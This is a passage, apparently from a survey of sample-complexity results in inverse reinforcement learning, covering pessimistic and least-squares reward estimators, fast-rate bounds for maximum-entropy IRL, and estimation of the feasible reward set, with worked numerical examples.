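where v is a reference vector that the learner chooses. (The printed theorem averages the optimal policy's features over starting states only, and it uses |T| instead of |T|² in the penalty. The proofs behind it need the full feature expectation and |T|².) Subtracting v changes no ranking, but it can make the bound much smaller, because choices reveal only differences between trajectories. A feature shared by every trajectory has no variation in D, yet it would still count in μ(π*) if v were zero. Zhu and colleagues suggest using the most common feature vector in the data as v.

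The second factor measures how well the data cover the features of the optimal policy only. In the four-option example with v = 0 and λ = 0, it equals 1 for every option and every q. The small options lie in the weak direction, but their features shrink in proportion to q, which cancels the small eigenvalue. The guarantee therefore does not get worse as q falls, even though the bound on the weights does. The penalty is also the same for every option in this example, so pessimism and the plain estimate lead to the same choice.

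Zhu and colleagues give an example with pairwise comparisons in which a learner that uses the maximum-likelihood estimate does worse than a pessimistic one. Four options have rewards of −0.9, −1, 0 and 0.1, and a person compares the first two repeatedly but the second with the third only once. In that single comparison, the person prefers the second option about 27% of the time. When this happens, the maximum-likelihood estimate gives too much weight to the feature that the first two options share, and the learner picks one of them. Its expected loss is therefore at least 0.1 however many comparisons it sees. A pessimistic learner penalizes that feature because only one comparison bears on it, and its loss shrinks like 1/√n. Simulations with 10 to 500 comparisons showed the same pattern.

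In IRL, each time a maximum-entropy expert chooses a trajectory, it rejects all the others available, so D depends only on where the demonstrations start, not on what the expert chooses. Coverage is poor if few demonstrations start in places where a feature varies. For example, if almost all recorded trips cross a flat city, a single odd trip through the hills could determine the weight on hills. Pessimism would keep a learner from relying on that weight.

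However, the penalty from Lemma 6.1 is far too large to use directly. For weights (0.5, −0.5) and 1,000 choices, ε_n is about 31 even with C = 1, while the options' rewards differ by at most 2.

### Selecting one reward by least squares

Lemma 6.1 relies on a linear reward to limit what the observer has to learn. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues, 2025) uses no features and instead applies a rule to select one of the many rewards that fit the expert's behavior. The expert is soft-optimal with a known temperature τ, transitions can be random, and the data are one long trajectory of N steps instead of several separate ones.

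They show that a reward is compatible with the expert's policy π_E exactly when it has the form

R(s, a) = τ ln π_E(a | s) + f(s) − γE[f(s′)]

for some function f of the state, where E[f(s′)] is the average of f over the next state. The terms with f are potential shaping. From this set they select the reward with the smallest average square, weighted by how often the expert visits each state and takes each action. Exactly one reward has this property.

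In the four-option example, the selected reward is the true reward minus the expert's average reward. For weights (1, 0) and q = 0.1, the options' selected rewards are 0.535, −1.465, −0.365 and −0.565. In problems with several states, the shaping terms generally make the selected reward different from w·φ even if the true reward is linear, so an observer cannot read the weights directly from it.

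The estimator first fits a policy to the recording by maximum likelihood, with an optional penalty, and then applies the least-squares rule to τ times its logarithm. The main theorem makes three assumptions. The expert's process has to forget its starting point within a limited number of steps, called the mixing time. Every policy in the fitted class must give every action a probability of at least α in every state. The class must also have a limited size, described by a number D_F that acts like a count of parameters. If the class contains the expert's policy and there is no penalty, the average squared error of the reward is at most of order

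τ² · D_F · (mixing time)/N,

up to logarithmic factors and a term for the failure probability. A policy class that does not contain the expert's policy adds an error that more data cannot remove.

The bound contains no trajectory count and depends on α only through its logarithm. Since α becomes exponentially small as the range of rewards grows, the bound depends on this range polynomially instead of exponentially. The choice of error measure makes this possible, because it gives little weight to mistakes about actions the expert rarely takes.

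The same error measure can also be small when the weights differ substantially. At q = 0.1, the rewards selected for weights (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.5) are about 0.06 apart in this norm. To recover the weights, an observer would still have to regress the estimated reward on the features and divide by a small eigenvalue.

Learning is slower without a parametric policy class. If the soft-optimal action values have b bounded derivatives and the state has d dimensions, Belomestny and colleagues obtain a squared error of order N^(−2b/(2b+d)) after N steps, up to logarithms. They also prove a lower bound with the same exponent for estimating a compatible reward when f is fixed. With b = 2 and d = 4, halving the error, which quarters the squared error, takes 16 times as many steps.

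These results require the observer to apply the least-squares rule exactly, which requires knowing the transition probabilities and how often the expert visits each state. Belomestny and colleagues also construct an estimator that needs neither. It approximates the transitions with a set of basis functions and uses a second, independent recording of the expert. Its error bound contains the smallest eigenvalues of two matrices of average products of the basis functions, each raised to the power −4. If both eigenvalues fall by a factor of 100, this part of the bound grows by a factor of 10¹⁶. The bound is probably much larger than the actual error, but it means near dependence among the basis functions can matter even in a method that uses no reward features.

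## Fast rates for entropy-regularized inverse reinforcement learning

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove a bound that does not depend on the number of possible trajectories and stays close to the classical large-sample approximation. It also covers random transitions and experts who do not fit the model exactly. They call the rate fast because the estimator's excess loss shrinks like 1/n, where n is the number of demonstrations, while earlier bounds on that loss shrink only like 1/√n.

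### The min-max loss

Let φ̂ be the average feature return of the demonstrations. The loss of a weight vector w is

L̂(w) = max over π of [ w·μ(π) + τ·Ent(π) ] − w·φ̂,

where τ is the temperature and Ent(π) is the policy's expected total entropy. The first part is the best total that any policy can reach under w, including the bonus for randomness, and the policy that reaches it is the soft-optimal one. The second part is what the demonstrations earned under the same weights. The observer picks the weights ŵ, among those of length at most W, under which the demonstrations fall least short of the best. Apart from the entropy bonus, this is the kind of game between weights and policies that Syed and Schapire studied.

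For any fixed policy, the expression is linear in w. The loss is the maximum of these linear functions, so it is convex and every local minimum is a global minimum. An algorithm can minimize it by playing the game repeatedly, adjusting the weights against the current policy and the policy against the current weights. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that if both updates use suitable online-learning methods, the loss at the average of the weights over N rounds is within order 1/√N of the minimum.

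In the four-option example, the maximum at temperature 1 is ln Z(w), so the min-max loss is the negative log-likelihood of the maximum-entropy model, though the two differ in general.

### When the loss equals the likelihood

Let V_t(s) be the soft-optimal value of being in state s at step t. A soft-optimal expert takes an action with a probability whose logarithm, times τ, is the value of the action minus the value of the state. The value of the action is its reward plus the expected value of the next state. Adding this up along a trajectory ξ makes most of the state values cancel, and what remains is

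−τ · ln(probability of the actions) = [ max over π of (w·μ(π) + τ·Ent(π)) − w·φ(ξ) ] + δ₀ + δ₁ + … + δ_{H−1}.

The bracket is the trajectory's min-max loss. Each δ_t is the value of the state that actually came next minus its expected value, so it measures the agent's luck at that step. (δ₀ is the luck of the starting state.)

The δ_t terms average to zero over infinitely many trajectories, whatever policy the expert follows, so the population min-max loss is τ times the negative log-likelihood, and the same weights minimize both. The equality also holds in a finite sample if transitions and the starting state are deterministic, because every δ_t is then zero. Otherwise, the δ_t terms rarely cancel completely, and the two methods generally return different weights.

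This qualification is easy to miss. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) concludes that fitting a later version of the maximum-entropy model, which counts only the randomness in the agent's choices, is equivalent to maximizing the likelihood of the data. Rawat and Rust also equate the two, and give the gradient of the log-likelihood as the observed feature return minus the model's feature expectation. When transitions are random, that expression is the gradient of the min-max objective and matches the log-likelihood gradient only on average.

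A second equivalence holds even with random transitions. For any set of policies, if each policy π is given the reward τ ln π(a | s), every state has a soft-optimal value of zero. The value is then the same whichever state a transition leads to, so min-max IRL over these rewards is the same problem as maximum likelihood over the policies. Behavioural cloning by maximum likelihood is thus a special case of min-max IRL, as is the first step of Belomestny and colleagues' method when it uses no penalty. Rawat and Rust call the reward ln π(a | s) a trivial estimator because it reproduces the behaviour perfectly but generally differs from the true reward.

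### Curvature and effective dimension

To compute the curvature matrix K of this loss, let A_t be the feature advantage of the action at step t, which is the expected sum of features from then on given the action, minus the same expectation before the agent has chosen. Then

K = (1/τ) · (E[A₁A₁ᵀ] + … + E[A_HA_Hᵀ]),

with the average taken under the soft-optimal policy for w. Only variation that the agent's own choices cause adds to the curvature. With deterministic dynamics there is no other variation, and K is the covariance matrix of the soft-optimal policy's feature return divided by τ.

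Let w* be the weights that minimize the loss in the population. If the expert is soft-optimal under some weights of length at most W, these are w*. From here on, K is the curvature at w* and λ is its smallest eigenvalue. Classical theory says that, in large samples, the average squared weighted error is

E‖ŵ − w*‖²_K ≈ d*/n, with d* = tr(Σ_E K⁻¹),

where Σ_E is the covariance matrix of the expert's feature returns. The number d* is the effective dimension. It compares the total variation in the feature return, which makes the estimate noisy, with the variation that carries information about the weights. For a soft-optimal expert in a deterministic environment, Σ_E = τK, so d* = τk, where k is the number of features.

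Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also measure how well the learner imitates the expert, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the expert's and the learner's distributions over trajectories. This trajectory divergence is the average, over the expert's trajectories, of the logarithm of each trajectory's probability under the expert divided by its probability under the learner. For a soft-optimal expert, the large-sample average of the trajectory divergence is d*/(2τn), which is k/(2n) in a deterministic environment.

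Neither d* nor k/(2n) depends on how nearly dependent the features are. Suppose the expert in the four-option example has weights close to zero and so chooses almost uniformly. The eigenvalues of K are then 1 and q². After 1,000 choices, the classical approximation gives:

| Average error | q = 1 | q = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error in the weights | 0.002 | 0.101 |
| Squared weighted error | 0.002 | 0.002 |
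| Trajectory divergence | 0.001 | 0.001 |

The typical error in the weights is 1/q times as large along the weak direction as along the strong one, but a weight error of a given size changes the rewards only q times as much, so the typical reward error is the same in both directions. By Pinsker's inequality, a divergence of 0.001 means that the probability of any event differs by at most about 2 percentage points between expert and learner.

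Keeping the trajectory divergence small is a stronger form of imitation than matching feature expectations. A learner that does so takes the two small options about as often as the expert does, while the max-margin algorithm's mixture never took them. Foster and colleagues derive a performance guarantee for any bounded reward from such a divergence.

### The fast-rate theorem

Two more constants appear in the theorem. F is the largest possible norm of a feature return from any step onwards. G bounds the norm of the sum of the feature advantages along a trajectory, and is at most 2F in a deterministic environment and 2HF in general.

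Theorem 4.4 applies once the sample size reaches

n ≥ C · (G ln(1/δ)/(τλ)) · max(G d*/τ, F).

With probability at least 1 − δ, the error then satisfies

‖ŵ − w*‖²_K ≤ C · ( d* ln(1/δ)/n + F² ln²(1/δ)/(λn²) ).

Here C stands for numerical constants that do not depend on the problem. With the same probability, the learner's trajectory divergence from the expert exceeds that of w* by at most a constant times the same bracketed expression divided by τ.

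For the same weights, weighted error and confidence, Zhu and colleagues' earlier lemma required about 95 million choices, while the constants from Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's proof give about 19,000 at q = 1. At q = 0.1 the number is about 118,000, which is the minimum sample size. The range of rewards now matters mainly through λ, which can still be tiny when the expert nearly always takes the same option.

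The expert need not be soft-optimal. If the expert always takes option (1, 1), Σ_E and d* are both zero, and a single observation is enough to find w*, which is (0.707, 0.707) when weights have length at most 1. But the soft-optimal policy for these weights takes option (1, 1) only 65% of the time. The resulting divergence of 0.44 comes from the model, so more data cannot reduce it.

### How the proof works

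The feature expectation μ_E of the expert enters the population loss only through the term −w·μ_E, and the sample loss has φ̂ in its place. The two losses therefore differ by a linear function of w, and both have the same curvature. Write e = φ̂ − μ_E for the sampling error and u = ŵ − w* for the error in the weights. Because ŵ minimizes one loss and w* the other,

u·(∇L(ŵ) − ∇L(w*)) ≤ u·e ≤ ‖u‖_K · ‖e‖_{K⁻¹}.

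The second step applies the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, using a weighted norm for one vector and the inverse-weighted norm for the other. Abbeel and Ng's guarantee uses the same inequality with Euclidean norms.

If the loss were exactly quadratic, the left side would equal ‖u‖²_K, and dividing by ‖u‖_K would finish the argument. The actual loss has a curvature that changes with the weights, though not abruptly. Its third derivative is an average of products of three advantages, while the second derivative averages products of two. The extra factor is at most G/τ per unit of distance in the weights. Moving the weights by a Euclidean distance r thus changes the curvature in any direction by a factor of at most e^{rG/τ}. This property is called pseudo-self-concordance. As long as r is at most τ/G, the left side is at least (1 − 1/e)‖u‖²_K, and so

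‖u‖_K ≤ 1.6 · ‖e‖_{K⁻¹}.

The mean of ‖e‖²_{K⁻¹} equals d*/n, which is why the effective dimension appears. A vector version of Bernstein's inequality shows that, with high probability, ‖e‖_{K⁻¹} is at most √(2d* ln(2/δ)/n) + 4F ln(2/δ)/(n√λ). Squaring this bound gives the two terms in the theorem.

It remains to show that ŵ is close enough to w* for the curvature argument to apply, which requires a minimum sample size. The general method comes from *Finite-sample Analysis of M-estimators using Self-concordance* (2018), which treats logistic regression among other problems. For losses of this type, that paper's minimum sample size is proportional to the product of the number of parameters, the effective dimension, and a constant that describes the curvature at the best fit. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour adapt the argument to bounded weights and features.

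They also prove a version that holds for every n. In this version, the bound on the squared weighted error is larger by a factor of up to (1 + 2GW/τ)², and the bound on the divergence by a factor of up to 1 + 2GW/τ. For 1,000 choices in the four-option example with W = 1 and δ = 0.05, this version bounds the divergence by 0.17 at q = 1 and by 0.66 at q = 0.1, while the typical divergence is 0.001 in both cases.

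### Where the smallest eigenvalue enters

λ is not visible in the theorem's leading term, but it appears in five other places. The table evaluates each one for the four-option example, with a nearly uniform expert, 95% confidence and the constants from the proof.

| Role of λ | q = 1 | q = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Identifiability: λ must be positive | 1 | 0.01 |
| Minimum sample size, proportional to 1/λ for fixed d* | 1,200 | 118,000 |
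| Choices needed before the second-order term, F² ln²(1/δ)/(λn²), is the smaller one | 30 | 3,000 |
| General bound on the effective dimension, F²/λ | 2 | 200 |
| Largest ratio of squared ordinary error to squared weighted error, 1/λ | 1 | 100 |

If the first condition holds for one weight vector, it holds for all of them, because the directions with eigenvalue zero are the same for every w. When some direction has eigenvalue zero, the theorem still holds for the remaining part of the weights, with λ replaced by the smallest positive eigenvalue.

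The general bound F²/λ is useful only when no tighter bound is available. The effective dimension here is 2 for every q, so at q = 0.1 the general bound is 100 times too large.

The minimum sample size is harder to judge, but in the four-option example it is larger than necessary. After 1,000 choices at q = 0.1, the typical error along the weak direction is 0.32, which changes no option's reward by more than 0.05. Such a change barely affects the curvature, so the classical approximation is accurate long before 118,000 choices. The minimum is too large because the proof measures distance in the weights by Euclidean length and combines it with G, the largest advantage in any direction.

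A small eigenvalue can also arise because the expert rarely does something, and then the minimum partly reflects a real effect. For example, suppose a driver takes a hilly detour on 1% of trips, and a single feature is 1 on the detour and 0 otherwise. The eigenvalue is 0.0099, almost the same as in the four-option example at q = 0.1. After 100 trips, there is a 37% chance that the observer has seen no detours, in which case the best-fitting weight is as negative as the observer allows. If the limit is −10 and the true weight is −4.6, the squared weighted error is 0.29, compared with the classical approximation of 0.01. The divergence is about nine times its usual size.

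Some experimental evidence suggests that the condition is pessimistic. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) extend the fast rates to an observer who chooses the environment for each demonstration. Their theorem has a similar condition, in the form of a warm-up phase that lasts until the observer has enough information in every direction. The observer cannot compute the length of this phase because it depends on the unknown weights. In experiments on small random environments and mazes, their method did at least as well without the warm-up as with it, and they call the condition conservative.

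### A matching lower bound

Theorem 4.5 shows that the leading term has the right order. Pick any weight vector at which the curvature matrix has no zero eigenvalue, and suppose the observer knows the expert's weights up to an arbitrarily small neighbourhood of it. For large enough n, every estimator still has, for some expert in the neighbourhood, a squared weighted error of at least

c · τk/n

with probability at least one half. The proof places at least 8^k weight vectors in a small ellipsoid. They are far enough apart that a good estimate would identify the right one, but so close that n trajectories carry too little information to do so. As in Komanduru and Honorio's lower bound, Fano's inequality completes the argument.

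With deterministic dynamics and a soft-optimal expert, d* = τk, so the upper and lower bounds both have order τk/n up to logarithmic factors. The constant c in the lower-bound proof is 0.00014, while the corresponding constant in the upper bound is about 14 for a failure probability of one half. The classical value of 1 lies between them.

The lower bound also shows that near dependence must make the weights themselves harder to estimate. Suppose the observer in the four-option example already knows the sum of the two weights, so that only the component along the weak direction is unknown. Theorem 4.5, applied to this one-dimensional problem, gives a squared error of at least c/(q²n) in that component for a nearly uniform expert. An observer who does not know the sum cannot do better, so the factor of 100 in the weights' squared error between q = 1 and q = 0.1 is unavoidable.

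### Noise that the agent does not control

The cancellation that protects imitation depends on Σ_E being proportional to K. Random transitions add variation to the feature return without adding curvature. For a soft-optimal expert, the effective dimension becomes

d* = τk + tr(Σ_dyn K⁻¹),

where Σ_dyn is the part of the covariance that the environment causes.

Suppose that, after each choice in the four-option example, someone flips a fair coin. Heads adds (1, −1)/√2 to the feature return and tails subtracts it, so the coin moves the return by one unit along the weak direction. Random traffic has a similar effect in route choice when it changes the travel time but not the distance. The agent cannot influence the coin, so it chooses as before and K stays the same. The effective dimension rises from 2 to 2 + 1/q², which is 3 at q = 1 and 102 at q = 0.1.

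After 1,000 choices, the classical approximation now gives:

| Average error with the coin | q = 1 | q = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error in the weights | 0.003 | 10.1 |
| Squared weighted error | 0.003 | 0.102 |
| Trajectory divergence | 0.0015 | 0.051 |

At q = 0.1, imitation is about 50 times worse than without the coin. The squared error in the weights is about 100 times larger, because it grows like 1/q⁴ instead of 1/q². The minimum sample size, which is proportional to d*/λ, rises from 118,000 to about 6 million.

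The min-max learner does badly because it attributes random variation in the coin flips to the expert. In 1,000 flips, an excess of about 32 heads over tails is typical, and it shifts the average feature return by 0.032 along the weak direction. Because the small options move the feature return so little, the learner needs a weight of about 3.2 along that direction to match this average. It then predicts that an expert choosing between the two small options would pick (0.1, −0.1) about 71% of the time, whereas the true figure is 50%.

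These numbers assume that the limit W on the length of the weights is large, for example 10. With W = 1, the learner cannot reach a weight of 3.2, and the weak direction can add at most about 0.005 to the divergence. A tight limit helps only if the true weights satisfy it.

Exact dependence does less harm than near dependence here. At q = 0, the weak direction has no effect on behaviour, so the observer can remove it by projecting the features onto the remaining direction. The coin then disappears from the data, and the effective dimension is 1. At q = 0.01, the observer cannot remove the weak direction without excluding some possible experts, and the effective dimension is 10,002.

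### What maximum likelihood does better

The likelihood of the actions depends on the expert's choice in each state, not on the transition that follows, so the coin in the coin example doesn't affect it. The effective dimension of maximum likelihood is k for any soft-optimal expert, however random the transitions are. For the min-max loss, the corresponding quantity is d*/τ, which is at least k. With 1,000 choices at q = 0.1, the average divergence is about 0.001 for maximum likelihood and 0.051 for the min-max learner.

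Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also prove a finite-sample guarantee for maximum likelihood by adapting the analysis of behavioural cloning. If the expert is soft-optimal, then with probability at least 1 − δ the squared Hellinger distance between the trajectory distributions is at most of order

ln(1/δ)/n + (k/n) · ln(e + WGn/(τk)).

The squared Hellinger distance between two distributions over trajectories is the sum of (√p − √p′)² over all trajectories, where p and p′ are the probabilities the two distributions assign to a trajectory. It is never larger than the divergence.

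This bound does not depend on a smallest eigenvalue and holds for any sample size. Its proof covers the set of allowed weights with small balls, so that all weight vectors in a ball give nearly the same trajectory probabilities. It then compares how well the balls fit the data, which does not require inverting a matrix. For 1,000 choices in the four-option example with W = 1 and δ = 0.05, the constants in the proof give a bound of about 0.09, with or without the coin and for every q.

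The guarantee also does not bound the error in the weights. If the expert does not fit the model, the guarantee includes an additional term, the logarithm of the largest ratio between the expert's trajectory probabilities and those under w*. This term can be infinite even when the divergence is finite.

### Statistical and computational efficiency

The drawback of maximum likelihood is that random transitions can make it nonconvex. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour give an example with two states, x and y, and two steps. The agent starts in x. Action a always leads to y, while action b leads to x or y with equal probability. Only the action taken at the second step earns a reward, which is θ_x for a in x, θ_y for a in y, and zero for b in either state.

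Suppose the only demonstration is an agent that takes b, lands in y and then takes a. The negative log-likelihood is 1.29 at (θ_x, θ_y) = (2, 4) and 1.48 at (−4, 2), but 1.64 at the midpoint (−1, 3), so it is not convex. Convexity fails because the transitions depend on the action. If only the starting state is random, the negative log-likelihood remains convex, as in the coin example.

For random transitions in general, the observer can therefore choose between a convex method that may use more data than necessary and a more accurate method that may be hard to compute. Even for finitely many states and actions, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour leave open whether any algorithm is both statistically optimal and computationally tractable.

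Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's equivalence result suggests that the conflict fades with more data. The population negative log-likelihood is the min-max loss divided by τ, which is convex, so the nonconvexity comes entirely from randomness that has not averaged out. For a fixed problem with λ > 0 and bounded weights, the curvature of the sample negative log-likelihood converges to a matrix whose eigenvalues are all positive. With enough data, the sample negative log-likelihood should then be convex over the whole range of allowed weights. The sample size needed depends on how large the random terms are relative to the smallest eigenvalue, so nearly dependent features can increase it. A full theorem would need to bound the random part of the curvature, which they leave to future work.

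Economists have worked on the same computational problem for decades. The direct approach that Rawat and Rust describe, the nested fixed point algorithm, searches by trial and error for the weights that maximize the likelihood, and solves the whole decision problem again for every candidate weight vector. With |S| states, each step of policy iteration in that solution takes on the order of |S|³ operations. Like any local search, the algorithm can stop at weights that do not maximize the likelihood if the estimation problem is not convex.

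Aguirregabiria and Mira's nested pseudo-likelihood method reverses the order: the observer first estimates the expert's policy directly from the observed choices. With that policy held fixed, the value of every action is a linear function of the weights plus a known term, so fitting the weights becomes an ordinary, convex logit regression. The observer then updates the policy using the new weights and can repeat the procedure. Small errors in the initial policy have no first-order effect on the soft-optimal values, so in large samples they do not reduce the accuracy of the weights. According to Rawat and Rust, if the repetitions converge, they give the same estimate as maximizing the likelihood of the choices directly.

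For problems with a manageable number of states, this largely answers the large-sample version of the open question. The finite-sample version remains open because the repetitions may not converge and the initial policy estimate can be poor in states the expert rarely visits.

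## Estimating the set of all rewards that fit

Maximum likelihood can single out one weight vector when the expert is soft-optimal, because the expert's mistakes show how much worse each option is. If the expert never makes mistakes, many rewards remain possible. A learner can pick one by a rule, as Komanduru and Honorio do when they take the smallest, or estimate the whole feasible reward set and leave the choice for later. Metelli, Ramponi, Concetti and Restelli began the statistical study of this second approach in *Provably Efficient Learning of Transferable Rewards* (2021).

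### Two descriptions of the set

Suppose a problem has S states, A actions and H steps, and its reward r_h(s, a) can depend on the step h and lies between −1 and 1. The implicit description of the feasible set extends Ng and Russell's inequalities to every step, requiring that no single deviation from the expert's policy increase the expected total reward.

The explicit description is a formula that generates the rewards. Lindner, Krause and Ramponi (2022), in *Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give it for a finite horizon. A reward is feasible exactly when it has the form

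r_h(s, a) = V_h(s) − E[V_{h+1}(s′)] − c_h(s, a) · 1{the expert never takes a in s at step h}

for some function V, with V_{H+1} = 0, and some c_h(s, a) ≥ 0. (Their printed formula has a plus sign before the expected next value, which should be a minus.) The function V turns out to be the value of each state under the expert's policy, and c is the loss from deviating once. The terms with V are potential shaping, which no expert's behaviour can rule out. The freedom to choose c exists only because an optimal expert does not show how bad the rejected actions are.

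For a deterministic expert, V has SH entries and c has S(A − 1)H, for a total of SAH, the same number as in the reward table. Watching an optimal expert therefore rules out some rewards but never reduces the dimension of the set of possible rewards. In the four-option example without features, the feasible set is all tables in which the chosen option has the highest reward.

### Errors in the set

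Metelli and colleagues compare the estimated set with the true one using the Hausdorff distance. This is the largest distance from any reward in either set to the closest reward in the other, so it measures error in both directions. The distance between two rewards is their largest difference in any state, action and step. Lindner and colleagues compare the two directions to recall and precision. For recall, the estimate must include a reward close to every possible true reward, and for precision, it must not include any reward far from all of them.

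Suppose the expert takes (1, 1), but an observer of the four options thinks the expert takes (q, −q). The true set contains a table with a reward of 1 for (1, 1) and −1 for the other three options. The closest table in which (q, −q) is at least as good as (1, 1) gives both a reward of 0, so the distance between the two sets is 1.

In general, the observer has estimates of the transition probabilities and of the expert's policy. The explicit formula makes it easy to see how errors in these estimates affect the set. Take any feasible reward, keep its V and c, and replace the true transitions and policy with the estimated ones. The result is feasible for the estimated problem, and it differs from the original reward by at most

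c_h(s, a) · |1 − 1̂| + |Σ (P̂(s′ | s, a) − P(s′ | s, a)) V_{h+1}(s′)|,

where 1 and 1̂ are the true and estimated indicators from the formula. The 2021 paper proved a bound of this kind with a discount factor, and Lindner and colleagues extended it to a finite horizon.

The new reward may fall slightly outside the range from −1 to 1. Shrinking it by a factor of 1 + ρ solves this problem and keeps it feasible. Here ρ is the largest value, over all states, actions and steps, of

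(H − h + 1) · ( |1 − 1̂| + ‖P̂ − P‖₁ ),

and ‖P̂ − P‖₁ adds up the errors in the probabilities of all next states. Metelli and colleagues obtain a Hausdorff distance of at most 2ρ/(1 + ρ). With ten steps and a total error of 0.01 in the transition probabilities, ρ is at most 0.1 and the distance at most 0.18. In the example of the misidentified option, ρ is 1 and the bound is 1, which is exact.

The policy term depends only on which actions the expert ever takes, not how often, because an optimal expert takes only optimal actions. One query per state and step is therefore enough to learn a deterministic policy. If the expert randomizes and takes some action very rarely, an observer can easily miss that action and keep rewards in the set that make it suboptimal. Theorems for unknown random policies therefore assume a minimum probability for every action the expert uses.

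The bound also assumes that every reward table is allowed. Metelli and colleagues show that it fails under some natural restrictions on the reward. For example, if the reward must be the same at every step, an arbitrarily small change in one transition probability can shift the feasible set by 1/4. A guarantee for the full set also does not automatically carry over to a single reward that some rule selects from it, and they leave open whether it does.

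### The minimax rate

Metelli and colleagues analyse a simple algorithm, uniform sampling, for a learner who knows the expert's policy and can query any state, action and step. In each round it draws one next state from every combination, and it stops when a confidence bound on every reward entry is below ε. With probability at least 1 − δ, the estimated set is then within ε of the true one, and the number of queries is at most of order

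H³SA · (S + log(1/δ)) / ε²,

up to logarithmic factors. They also prove that every algorithm needs at least this order of queries on some problem, so the rate is minimax optimal. If the transition probabilities are the same at every step, H² replaces H³ in both bounds.

The upper bound depends on how accurately each transition distribution must be estimated and how many distributions there are. The effect of a transition error is proportional to the remaining reward, which can be as large as H, so the transition probabilities must be accurate to about ε/H. This takes on the order of H²/ε² samples per distribution. There are SAH distributions, or SA if they do not change with the step.

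The extra factor of S arises because the guarantee covers all feasible rewards at once. For one fixed function V, Hoeffding's inequality bounds the error in its expected next value with about log(1/δ) samples, regardless of the number of states. But the feasible set contains rewards for many different V. For any pattern of errors in the estimated probabilities, some V is high wherever the estimate is too high and low wherever it is too low. Bounding the error in this worst case requires bounding the total size of the errors across all states, which takes about S + log(1/δ) samples.

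### The hard instances

The lower bound combines two small problems in which the expert always takes the same action a₀. In one, every action except one, a*, is equally likely to lead to a good or a bad state, where the agent then stays. The action a* leads to the good state slightly more often. To keep a₀ optimal when the good state has the higher reward, the immediate reward of a* must be lower than that of a₀. The learner must therefore find out which of the A actions is a*. A shift of about ε/H in the probability changes the total reward by about ε, and detecting it takes on the order of (H²/ε²) log(1/δ) samples for each action.

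In the other problem, a₀ leads to each of about S next states with equal probability. Each of the other actions makes half of these states slightly more likely and the other half slightly less likely. The number of possible patterns grows exponentially with S, so identifying one takes information proportional to S. By Fano's inequality, identifying the patterns requires about SH²/ε² samples per action.

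In the complete construction, the agent may encounter either problem in any of about S states and, if transitions can change between steps, at any of about H steps. Multiplying by these numbers gives the full rate.

The constants in the two bounds are far apart, though. For 10 states, 4 actions, 12 steps, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, the lower bound is about 29,000 queries and the upper bound is about 7.3 billion. The theorems establish how the number of queries grows with each quantity, but the gap is too wide to determine how many a particular problem needs.

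Estimating the set accurately also limits the loss from using it. If two rewards are within ε of each other, an optimal policy for one is within order Hε of optimal for the other.

### Learning by exploration

Few applications allow queries in arbitrary states. In Lindner and colleagues' setting, the learner starts from an initial state and has to act to reach the others, and the expert recommends an action in each state it visits. In their example, an agent can follow four paths to different objects, and the expert recommends the path to a carrot. The expert may like carrots best, or may prefer the treasure at the end of another path but consider that path too hard. The agent has to explore the paths to find out which explanations are possible.

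Their algorithm, AceIRL, maintains confidence intervals for the reward and plans its next episodes to visit states where these intervals are widest and matter most. It stops when the remaining uncertainty at the initial state is small enough. In their simulations, it needed fewer samples than simpler exploration strategies. Metelli and colleagues report its worst-case rate as H⁵SA/ε².

This rate has one factor of S less than the minimax rate, although exploring is harder than querying at will. Zhao, Wang and Bai (2024), in *Is Inverse Reinforcement Learning Harder than Standard Reinforcement Learning?*, give the rate as H⁴S²A/ε² episodes once the analysis covers all functions V at the same time. The missing S is therefore the price of a guarantee for every reward in the set. (An episode has H steps, which would explain the different power of H.)

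Zhao and colleagues also criticize the criterion. They construct pairs of problems at distance 0 by Lindner and colleagues' measure, even though the same V and c generate clearly different rewards in the two problems. Zhao and colleagues' measure compares the rewards that each V and c generate under the true and the estimated transitions. The difference between two rewards is the difference in a policy's value, averaged over the states the policy visits. States that no policy can reach have no effect, whereas the largest-difference measure would require accuracy there too.

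For this measure and all policies at once, their exploration algorithm needs on the order of H⁴S²A/ε² episodes. They also prove a lower bound of order H³SA · min(S, A)/ε², so the two bounds match in S and A when there are no more states than actions. But the upper bound holds only for ε below H⁻⁹(SA)⁻⁶. With 10 states, 4 actions and 10 steps, that is about 2 × 10⁻¹⁹, so no experiment would reach the values of ε that the theorem covers.

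### Learning from a fixed dataset

In many applications, the learner cannot explore. It has only a dataset that some behaviour policy produced, perhaps the expert's own, and the result depends on which states and actions this policy visited.

Zhao and colleagues measure the coverage with a number C*. For each combination of state, action and step, they divide the probability that the policy of interest reaches it by the probability that the behaviour policy does. C* is the sum of these ratios divided by HS. If the behaviour policy visits every combination that a deterministic policy of interest visits, but a tenth as often, C* is at most 10. If it never visits one of them, C* is infinite. Their algorithm needs on the order of H⁴S²C*/ε² episodes, plus a term in 1/ε that grows when the expert rarely takes some action.

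The algorithm is pessimistic, like Zhu and colleagues' learner, and keeps its estimated reward at or below the true one. A policy that does well under the estimated reward then also does well under the true one, as long as both rewards assign similar values to some good policy, such as the expert's. If the only data are trajectories from a deterministic expert, C* is at most 1 and the bound falls to order H³S²/ε². But the bound then covers only the value of the expert's behaviour, so the estimated rewards can still be wrong about everything the expert avoids.

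*Offline Inverse RL* (Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli, 2024) instead defines the feasible set as all reward functions for which the expert's policy earns the highest expected total reward from the start, even if that policy is not optimal in states it never reaches. This set still cannot be learned if the data leave out some actions, because which reward functions belong to it depends on where those actions lead.

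Two related sets remain learnable. The smaller contains the rewards that fit the expert whatever the unobserved actions do, and the larger contains the rewards that fit for at least one possible effect of those actions. The true feasible set lies between the two, and no learnable sets enclose it more tightly. Suppose a driver in the data never takes a certain tunnel. A reward that penalizes entering the tunnel heavily enough belongs to the smaller set. A reward that only counts travel time fits if the tunnel is slow but not if it is fast, so it belongs only to the larger set.

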